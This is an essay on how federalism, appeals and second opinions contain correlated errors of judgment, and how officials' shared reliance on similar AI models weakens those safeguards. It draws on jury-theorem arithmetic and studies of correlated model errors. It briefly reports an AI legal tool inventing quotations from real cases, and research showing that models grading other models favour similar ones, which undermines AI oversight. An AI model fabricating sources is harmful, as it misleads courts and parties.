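# Federalism, appeals and second opinions as safeguards against shared errors of judgment, and what a common AI adviser does to them

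## How can dividing authority keep a mistaken judgment from spreading?

Federal states, courts of appeal and medical second opinions all divide judgment by letting more than one person or body decide the same kind of question. In a federation such as the United States or Germany, national and regional governments share the power to make law, so fifty American state legislatures can give fifty answers to a question about licensing or sentencing. A court of appeal reviews another court's decision, and a patient who takes a diagnosis to another doctor gets a similar review privately. People defend these arrangements for several reasons, including local self-government and the fear of concentrated power. Another reason is that a mistake does less damage when someone else is free to decide differently.

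An error of judgment is a wrong conclusion that someone reaches in good faith and then acts on. This definition excludes corruption, such as taking a bribe, and bad luck, such as a patient's unforeseeable allergy. Many errors are practical, as when a legislature misjudges what a policy will cause. A moral error is a mistaken judgment about what is right, just or permissible. One statute can contain both kinds of error. If legislators keep the death penalty because they expect it to deter murder, murder rates elsewhere can support or undermine that prediction. If they also believe that murderers deserve to die, murder rates are not evidence for or against that belief.

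How much protection divided authority gives depends largely on how correlated the decision-makers' errors are. Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together because they have a common source. For example, two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook will tend to miss the same disease, so a second opinion protects a patient who visits both less than she thinks.

### Containment, comparison and correction

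Dividing authority can limit how far an error spreads (containment), help people notice it by setting it against other choices (comparison), and let someone else fix it (correction).

A state law is a simple example of containment because it applies only within that state. In 1932 the US Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required ice sellers to hold a licence. Even if the law was a mistake, someone selling ice in Texas could ignore it. Justice Louis Brandeis argued that states should be allowed to experiment because they could do so "without risk to the rest of the country". That is a slight overstatement, because some state policies, such as those on pollution, affect other states. Containment also does nothing for people in the state that made the mistake.

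Suppose a neighbouring state left the ice trade open. Buyers and officials could then compare prices and shortages in the two states. Without that neighbour, an Oklahoma official could compare the price of ice only with a guess about what it would have been in an open trade.

Correcting a decision takes both a reason to think it wrong and someone with the power to change it. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports two recent cases that a California judge described at a conference. In one, a California appellate court reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the parties' citations. In the other, a lawyer's AI tool had cited real cases but invented quotations from them, so merely confirming that the cases existed would not have revealed the error. The federal court of appeals for the Sixth Circuit vacated the result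 and appointed new counsel for the defendant. Reading the cited cases works as a check because their text does not depend on the tool.

These benefits can conflict. Brandeis was dissenting from a ruling that struck down the Oklahoma law under the federal Constitution, and the majority's reasoning bound all forty-eight states of the time. The ruling corrected one error and prevented others like it if the majority was right, but if the majority was wrong, its own error reached the whole country at once, and no state could keep a similar licensing law to show what had been lost.

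### Why moral errors are harder to find

Comparison works best for practical errors. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but many philosophers think moral judgments have no comparable test. To find out whether an adviser on ethics is right, a person has to reason about the ethical question herself, and if she can do that well, she has little need of the adviser. One answer is to use changes for the better or worse in the lives of people who take the advice as feedback. This helps in some cases, but somebody must still decide which changes count as better. The people who follow the advice may also be content while others whose lives nobody is watching, such as prisoners or foreigners, are wronged.

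When two neighbouring states reach opposite answers on a moral question, the contrast alone does not show which of them has erred, and it may not show that either has. Kolbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which neither side has made a mistake and neither would improve its position by giving up its belief. Matters of taste are the usual example, and he lists moral questions among the candidates. He explains such disagreements with a form of relativism. Seethaler, in *Faultless, Persistent, and Deep Moral Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion without relativism, arguing that if there are several basic moral principles that can conflict and have no general ranking, two people can weigh them differently without fault, even if moral truths are objective. For example, two states might both value privacy and public safety but draw the line on police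 searches in different places.

Disagreement alone does not settle the deeper dispute either. It is best known for its use against moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold independently of what people think or do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* points out that philosophers have also used it to support realism. Philosophers also differ on how much disagreement should unsettle a person who holds a controversial view. Sarah McGrath has argued that it should unsettle them a fair amount, and *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) challenges her argument.

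Even someone who accepts faultless disagreement can still say that a legislature made a moral error if its view rested on a false belief about the people concerned, or if it denied one group what it granted another and could not say why. When a neighbouring legislature decides differently, people have an occasion to ask for those reasons. Agreement is no safer a guide than disagreement, because its value as evidence depends on how the legislatures reached it. Fifty legislatures that agree after each has thought the question through provide more evidence than fifty that took the answer from one source.

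### How officials consult a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini uses a language model to reply to a question or instruction, known as a prompt, that the user types. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, warns that such a reply is the most likely combination of words and not necessarily the most accurate answer. It also warns that what chatbots say about the law often relies on American and historic law. This kind of bias comes from the training text, so it can affect every user who asks. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes a small example. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who had asked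 ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case, also asked it about "toboggan". It described a sled, but in parts of the United States the word also means a knitted cap, and a court there that relied on the answer would have missed the local usage.

Officials use these tools as they might use a junior assistant. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, feeds court filings into an AI tool, which produces a timeline of the case and the parties' claims. He may then ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Sometimes, when he knows the field well and has already decided the case, he has the tool draft the ruling. Legislators and their staff use AI in similar ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work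 of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes a congressional aide who writes spending amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, and a subcommittee that used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation.

The timing of the tool's use matters. Rodriguez decides and then drafts. In February 2026, half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles began trying Learned Hand, a program that can draft a tentative ruling for the judge to review and edit. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objected that seeing a draft before taking a position greatly influences the position judges take. He has a point, though the same worry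 applies to law clerks, who have long written drafts for judges. But each clerk works for one judge or a few, while Learned Hand's chief executive says that courts in ten states already use the program. Michigan's Supreme Court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal.

Formally separate decision-makers have a shared adviser when they consult the same AI system, or different systems that make similar errors. The definition includes different systems because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' answers resemble one another more than they resemble the truth.

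Officials are still far from all sharing one AI adviser. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that of 112 federal judges who answered a survey, more than 60% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 38.4% of the judges had used the most common tool, an AI feature of Thomson Reuters' legal research service Westlaw. Legislatures may be adopting AI faster. The newsletter post *A State of the Art Welcome* cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey in which the share of legislative staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, with ChatGPT and Copilot the most common choices. These figures include uses as minor as producing a summary or a list of dates, and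 they don't measure how often anyone adopts a tool's answer to a question.

Official policy mostly concerns who makes the final decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* provides that AI will support judicial decision-making and not replace it. A principle like this protects each judge's authority to decide, but it leaves open whether many judges may get that support from the same AI system.

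### Fifty jurisdictions and one adviser

Suppose fifty jurisdictions are considering the same bad rule, and each has a 10% chance of adopting it. If they judge separately, about five will adopt it, and the other forty-five will serve as a comparison. If all fifty instead follow one adviser that also errs 10% of the time, the expected number of adopters is still five, but either none will adopt the rule or all fifty will.

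The difference appears in the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average. A single yes-or-no decision with a 10% chance of error has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For fifty separate decisions, the variances add up to 4.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 2.1. With a shared adviser, one decision counts fifty times, so the variance is 50² × 0.09 = 225 and the standard deviation is 15.

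| | Fifty separate judgments | One adviser that all follow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with the bad rule | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | about 2.1 | 15 |
| Chance that no jurisdiction adopts it | about 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance that ten or more adopt it | about 2.5% | 10% |
| Chance that all fifty adopt it | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 10% |

The shared adviser does very well in the third row. Nine times in ten it spares every jurisdiction, which separate judgment almost never manages.

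The average does not show any of this because it counts mistakes without regard to where they fall. Over a hundred such rules, either arrangement would produce about 500 wrong adoptions. When states judge separately, nearly every bad rule has a few states that adopted it and many that did not. When they share an adviser, all fifty adopt the same ten or so bad rules. That leaves no state without the rule to compare against, move to, or copy a better statute from. Researchers can still compare the years before and after the rule, or look abroad, but those comparisons are poorer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for a person who applies to several firms: each firm's model may have a low error rate, but the applicant gains little from trying elsewhere if the models all fail on the same people.

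Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely similar ones. The name suggests a comparison with farming, where a single crop species can fail everywhere at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this analogy is drawn too quickly. Their main case is hiring. If there are ninety jobs and a hundred candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a firm that loses its favourite hires the next person on its list. That is a good answer for hiring, but it relies on the number of jobs being fixed, and the number of states that adopt a bad law is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a set score, a candidate would have a better chance with many algorithms than with one. Legislatures are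 closer to that case, because each can accept or refuse a rule whatever the others do.

The example also assumes that the adviser errs as often as the jurisdictions it replaces, and a real one might do better. If it erred 2% of the time, the expected number of bad adoptions would drop from five to one, but there would still be one chance in fifty that all the jurisdictions would make the same mistake.

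Its other simplification is that everyone follows the model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes errors as perfectly correlated when institutions use the same model. That is right if the model decides but too strong if it only advises, because officials ask different questions and sometimes reject the answers. When models act alone, something close to this all-or-nothing pattern does appear. In the experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and cases in which all were right or all were wrong were more common than independent errors would produce. A legislature also hears from committees, lobbyists and voters, so fifty legislatures with one adviser would probably fall between the two columns of the table. How close they were to the right-hand column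 would depend on how much of their reasoning came from other sources.

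## What makes two decision-makers independent of each other?

Decision-makers can be independent of each other in two senses. A decision-maker has institutional independence if no other body can give it orders, set its pay, remove it or put it under pressure. It has epistemic independence if it forms its judgment from sources and reasoning whose errors the other decision-makers do not share. The legislatures of Ohio and Texas are institutionally independent of each other, since neither can order the other to copy its laws, but they are not epistemically independent if they rely on the same adviser, because both may take the same wrong answer from it.

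### Neither kind guarantees the other

American federal judges have about as much institutional independence as any official. They normally serve for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. These protections shield a judge from a president who dislikes her rulings, but they don't stop two judges from making the same mistake. Suppose two judges in different states are deciding the same point of law with the same AI research tool, and it misses a precedent that would have changed the answer. Both get the law wrong in the same way, though nobody has pressured either of them.

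A junior food inspector is in the opposite position. Her manager can overrule her, transfer her or dismiss her. But she has visited the factory and taken her own samples, while he has read only the company's paperwork. If the paperwork is false, it will mislead him but not her. She is a check on his judgment, provided she reports what she found. A manager who can punish her may get her to keep quiet, so institutional independence often protects epistemic independence even though it cannot create it.

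Two strangers in different countries who study different records and never communicate have both kinds of independence. A bank branch that applies head office's lending rules has neither, because head office can replace the branch manager and any flaw in the rules affects every branch. Few people would treat refusals from ten branches of one bank as ten opinions about a borrower. That mistake is easier to make with the two judges, who sit in different courtrooms and sign their own rulings.

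### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 why several judgments can be better than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his result in modern terms. A group with an odd number of members, which prevents ties, chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one answer is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, above one half (competence). Whether one member is right makes no difference to the chance that another is (independence). Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

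Take nine judges who are each right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine. This gives 25.1% for five judges, 25.1% for six, 16.1% for seven, 6.0% for eight and 1.0% for all nine. Adding these up, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If all nine copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time, and eight of the judges might as well have stayed at home.

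Partial copying is closer to how people use an adviser. Suppose each judge copies the source in half of all cases, chosen at random, and otherwise judges alone. When the source is right, each judge is right 80% of the time and the majority is right 98% of the time. When the source is wrong, each judge is right 30% of the time and the majority 10%. Overall, the majority is right about 63% of the time, so copying in half the cases removes most of the gain from having nine judges.

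The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent judges is right only 27% of the time. The theorem applies only where there is a correct answer, and some philosophers deny that moral questions have one. According to the encyclopedia entry, this condition is weaker than moral realism, because a standard that a society settled on before the vote would be enough.

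### How many opinions do fifty opinions amount to?

Correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how strongly two people's errors go together. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, such as the number of jobs a minimum wage would cost. Each estimate has variance σ², and each pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

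σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Fifty opinions with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent opinions (50/15.7). Asking more people hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 3.3, which is 1 divided by the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces fifty opinions to the equivalent of about fourteen.

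The same arithmetic gives values between the two columns of the earlier table on fifty jurisdictions and one bad rule. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard deviation would be about 8.4.

This formula applies to the variance of an average, not to the chance that a majority vote is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains that each voter's accuracy and the correlation between each pair of voters are usually not enough to calculate that chance. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.25. All three might be right in 24% of cases, exactly two in 54% and none in 22%, so the majority would be right 78% of the time. Or all three might be right in 42% of cases, exactly one in 54% and none in 4%, so the majority would be right only 42% of the time. Three independent judges with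 the same individual accuracy would have a correct majority 65% of the time, so a positive correlation can help a majority, depending on how the errors are distributed across cases.

### Can people share an influence and still be independent?

Voters read the same newspapers and argue with each other. The philosopher John Rawls concluded that their votes are clearly not independent, and that simple reasoning like Condorcet's therefore does not apply. Later writers have disagreed about how much independence a group needs and what destroys it.

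A group may not need full independence. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a limit, though Kaniovski explains that this limit gets tighter as the group gets larger. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a suitable voting rule will approach the right answer as a group grows, despite correlation, as long as the average covariance between voters (correlation before rescaling) becomes small. That condition is plausible when each voter is influenced mainly by a few friends, because most pairs of voters in a large country have no friends in common. It is much less plausible with a shared adviser, because the average correlation does not fall when a fifty-first legislature joins fifty others in consulting the same system.

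Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that voters can share an influence and still be independent. His example has two voters and an opinion leader who is right 80% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time and agrees with the leader 60% of the time. Estlund chooses the remaining probabilities so that both voters are right in 36% of cases. Since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, each voter's chance of being right is the same whether or not the other is right. The voters also gain from the leader, since each is right only 55% of the time in a comparison case where they give the leader no special attention.

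The example proves that this is possible, but only because two patterns cancel out exactly. The two voters split more often than they would by chance when the leader is right, and they are always both right or both wrong when the leader is wrong. There is no reason to expect these patterns to cancel out exactly in a real electorate.

Estlund imagines following the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten, in the belief that he can tell when to reject their advice. If the paper is right 70% of the time and he is really picking at random, he will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Estlund calculates that for such readers to stay independent of one another, each would have to be right at least 70% of the time, which would take some skill at spotting the paper's mistakes. Similarly, if officials overrule an AI adviser in three cases out of ten, that is good evidence of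 independence only if they tend to choose the cases where it is wrong.

A reliable adviser makes independence harder to maintain. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) presents a model in which the jury theorem can fail when the opinion leader's views are reliable. Following someone who is usually right is sensible, but everyone who does so will also share that person's mistakes. An adviser that never erred would not cause this problem.

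In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Counting how many other experts support each one is not enough, because another person's agreement is evidence that an expert is right only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the expert been wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it uncritically.

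*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can add something even when they are not independent. This seems right for followers who exercise some judgment. A doctor who always defers to one colleague may have chosen him after watching him work for ten years, and her choice is some evidence that he is good. She might also stop deferring if he recommended something absurd. Her agreement is still weaker evidence than that of a doctor who has examined the patient herself.

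### Common causes

Decision-makers can fail to be independent even if they have no contact. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal independence, where people's opinions do not affect each other, from probabilistic independence, where one person's opinion carries no information about another's. If sunshine makes jurors more lenient, two jurors who never speak will still tend to acquit on the same days. The weather is a common cause of their opinions, and a textbook, a misleading witness or a prejudice can be one too. Two nineteenth-century judges who had never met could both have assumed that a wife should not own property, because both grew up among people who thought so.

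Dietrich and Spiekermann compare four definitions of independent opinions, which differ in what they hold fixed:

- Nothing. Competent jurors usually fail this test, because one juror's guilty vote is a sign that the defendant is guilty and therefore that another juror will vote the same way.
- The correct answer. This is the usual definition in work on Condorcet's theorem, but it fails if the weather affects the jurors as well.
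- Every common cause. Opinions always pass this test as long as they do not influence each other.
- Every common cause and the correct answer. Jury theorems need the correct answer too, because they concern the chance of being right and not merely of agreeing.

The last definition is the most suitable for judging how reliable a group is, but once the common causes are fixed, nobody can assume that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If every witness in a trial lies to protect a guilty defendant, most jurors will probably acquit, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore divide problems into easy ones, where the evidence and circumstances lead people towards the truth, and hard ones, where they lead people away from it. In their model, the accuracy of a growing majority approaches but does not exceed the share of problems that are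 easy.

Suppose two thirds of the nine judges' cases are easy and each judge gets 80% of those right, while a third are hard and each judge gets only 20% of those right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right 66% of the time, compared with 73% under full independence, and even a million judges could not raise it above two thirds.

A shared adviser is a new common cause, and it can change which cases are hard. It can make a hard case easy for all nine judges by finding a document that everyone would have overlooked, or make an easy case hard for them all by inventing a document.

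Correlation between decision-makers is not bad in itself, because good evidence also produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if one juror is right, the shared evidence was probably sound, so the others are probably right too. Two judges who each decided by tossing a coin would be independent, but their decisions would be useless. When people pool their evidence in discussion, their opinions become more alike, but each person has more evidence to go on. The danger to divided authority is shared error, and withholding good evidence from people to make them disagree would be a poor way to reduce it.

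### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers needed to know whether people who work separately make independent mistakes because of a method called N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million runs.

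Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other but could use any reference books. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

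Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the same mistakes as others.

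Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults affected two or more programs, and they suggested two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Or testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to individual programmers and leave the misunderstandings that many of them share. If the second explanation is right, the errors that get through any system of review will be more correlated than the errors people started with.

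The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed their work. They had tested only whether versions fail independently, and had never claimed that the method was useless. Their results suggest that it can work well. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any of the million cases, so a majority vote of all 27 would always have been right. Real systems have far fewer versions, though. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps.

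Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

The students had no common adviser, and their errors were correlated anyway. Legislatures and courts that work separately probably start with some correlation too, so the harm from a shared adviser is the correlation it adds. Programmers may soon have to make the same comparison, because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again. How much protection those versions give will depend on how similar the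 models' mistakes are.

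## How alike are the mistakes of today's AI systems?

Two officials can get the same mistake from AI in three ways. First, they may use the same product, as is already common in recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how many employers screen applicants with software from the same few vendors. Second, they may use products with different names that companies have built on one base model, a general-purpose model that a developer trains first and then adapts. Third, they may use models that different companies trained separately but that still make similar errors.

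A shared product is the easiest to notice, because an official can find out what the neighbouring state has bought, but a shared base model can be hard to spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also read images, did so 97% of the time, which makes sense if Meta built one on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, so a city that used one to check the other would hardly have had a second opinion. The researchers knew of no public statement that these two models are related.

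### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, because an answer key makes mistakes easy to count. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, and each picked one of the three wrong options at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. With ten options, nine of them wrong, chance agreement drops to a ninth, or about 11%.

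*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two public collections of test results to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 harder questions, most of which had ten options. There, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance.

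Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers try to make the wrong options tempting, so two students who have never met will often choose the same wrong answer. The study acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to the truth than others.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looks at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong answer to each question would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share varied fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. If fifty legislatures consult different models and get a scatter of wrong answers, the disagreement alerts them to a problem, but they get no such warning when every model gives the same wrong answer.

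Current models still make enough mistakes for this to matter in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 current models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model was right 90.5% of the time and the worst 57.7%. When the models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. Scores like these do not show whether models make the same mistakes, because two models that are each right 80% of the time might miss the same questions or entirely different ones.

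### Are better models more alike?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that models from the same company share more errors, by about 2 percentage points on the four-option test and 7 on the harder one. Accuracy made a bigger difference on the four-option test. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. If each were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%, according to the study's statistical model.

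Accurate models will obviously agree a lot on right answers, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a score that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

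(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The score is 0 for two independent models and rises as they agree more. If the two models in the example agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be about 0.53 (0.10/0.19). The full version also uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers, so companies reusing their own work could not explain the result.

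Nobody has shown why better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, and that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Another possibility is that improving a model removes the mistakes peculiar to it and leaves the common ones, as Knight and Leveson suggested testing might do to programs. The models in these studies are now more than a year old, so if the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's best models are more alike than those of the models studied.

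Similar mistakes also make one model a weaker check on another. Goel and colleagues had models grade written answers without an answer key. A large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues found that every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, not just those from its own family, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

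### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Nikhil Garg co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and later co-wrote a serious objection to it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. Similarly, two students who both miss a hard question on a physics exam have not necessarily copied from each other or had the same teacher.

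To allow for difficulty, they use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Models count as correlated only if they agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would predict. When Jo and colleagues applied this baseline to the same two test collections, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

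That result is not a conclusive refutation, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. A question counts as hard if many models miss it, so if all the models share a flaw, every question that exposes the flaw will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when analysed alone, even though one company had made them all. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models to the analysis. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. Their two experiments do not establish whether the models in the four-option collection are independent or so similar that the method cannot detect the similarity.

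If every state acts on the same wrong answer from its AI adviser about the effects of a bail law, they all make the same mistake, whether the models share a flaw or the question was hard. For divided authority, this dispute therefore matters less than whether officials would have made that mistake without the models, so the most useful baseline is how people decide without them.

### How do models compare with people?

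In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States and 16 models the same simple tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a disease. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a reward by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third by giving a different one. The people could win a real dollar, while the models were only promised a reward in the prompt. The table gives the share of pairs whose answers matched.

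| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When the models were told to differ, agreement between copies of one model fell by more than half, and agreement between different models fell by three quarters. But in every row the models were more alike than the people. Models also differed widely in how often their copies matched. When the prompt rewarded differing, copies of Gemma3-27B still matched 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time.

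Naming Paris is not an error, so this experiment measures similarity rather than shared mistakes. But similarity can still matter when a policy question has several acceptable answers. If fifty states each asked the same model for a scheme to reduce truancy, they would probably try a narrower range of schemes than if each had asked its own teachers.

### Moral verdicts

Researchers can use an answer key to show that two models have made the same mistake about a statute. Questions about assisted dying or the treatment of animals have no agreed answer key, so if all the models gave the same verdict on one, researchers could report the agreement but could not simply count it as a shared error.

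*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares agreement among models with agreement among human readers, and reports the result in its title. It also warns researchers who use models in place of survey respondents: "A population simulated from several models is not several populations." An official who asked three models how the public would see a moral question might mistake three similar answers for a consensus among voters.

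This is weak evidence about moral verdicts. Models that interpret a text the same way, or choose the same wrong exam answer, might still differ about whether a punishment is just, or they might agree even more on moral questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that different companies' models may become alike partly because developers train them on human ratings of their answers. If raters at every company prefer the same cautious reply to a moral question, the companies' models could all learn to give it.

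### Do similar models lead to the same decisions?

What happens to a person or a policy may depend on more than a model's answer to one question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a simulation in which up to twenty firms rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviews its top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would have rejected them too.

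Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, test this worry against its opposite, multiplicity. Under multiplicity, many models are about equally accurate but give different answers about the same person, so the outcome depends on which model someone happened to choose. They ran 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four wordings of the prompt, and the paper places the results between the two extremes. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. This need not contradict the hiring simulation, where each firm had to turn away three quarters of the applicants.

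Rewording the prompt also produced some variety, even with a single model, so officials who write their own questions may get somewhat different answers from the same product. An agency that gives all its staff a standard prompt would lose that variety.

Buying AI systems from different companies may add less variety than a buyer expects. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which fifty AI agents each chose one of twenty haulage firms to carry a load. On the first day, agents using OpenAI's GPT sent between 34 and 38 of their fifty requests to the same firm. Agents using Claude and Gemini also chose that firm more often than any other. Dividing the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect on how concentrated the market became. The firms differed in price and reliability, so the most popular one may have been the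 best offer.

### Do people take up the models' errors?

An error that models share harms divided authority only when people act on it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro lists three conditions for a harmful monoculture in forecasting: the models have systematic biases, different models have the same biases, and people absorb them.

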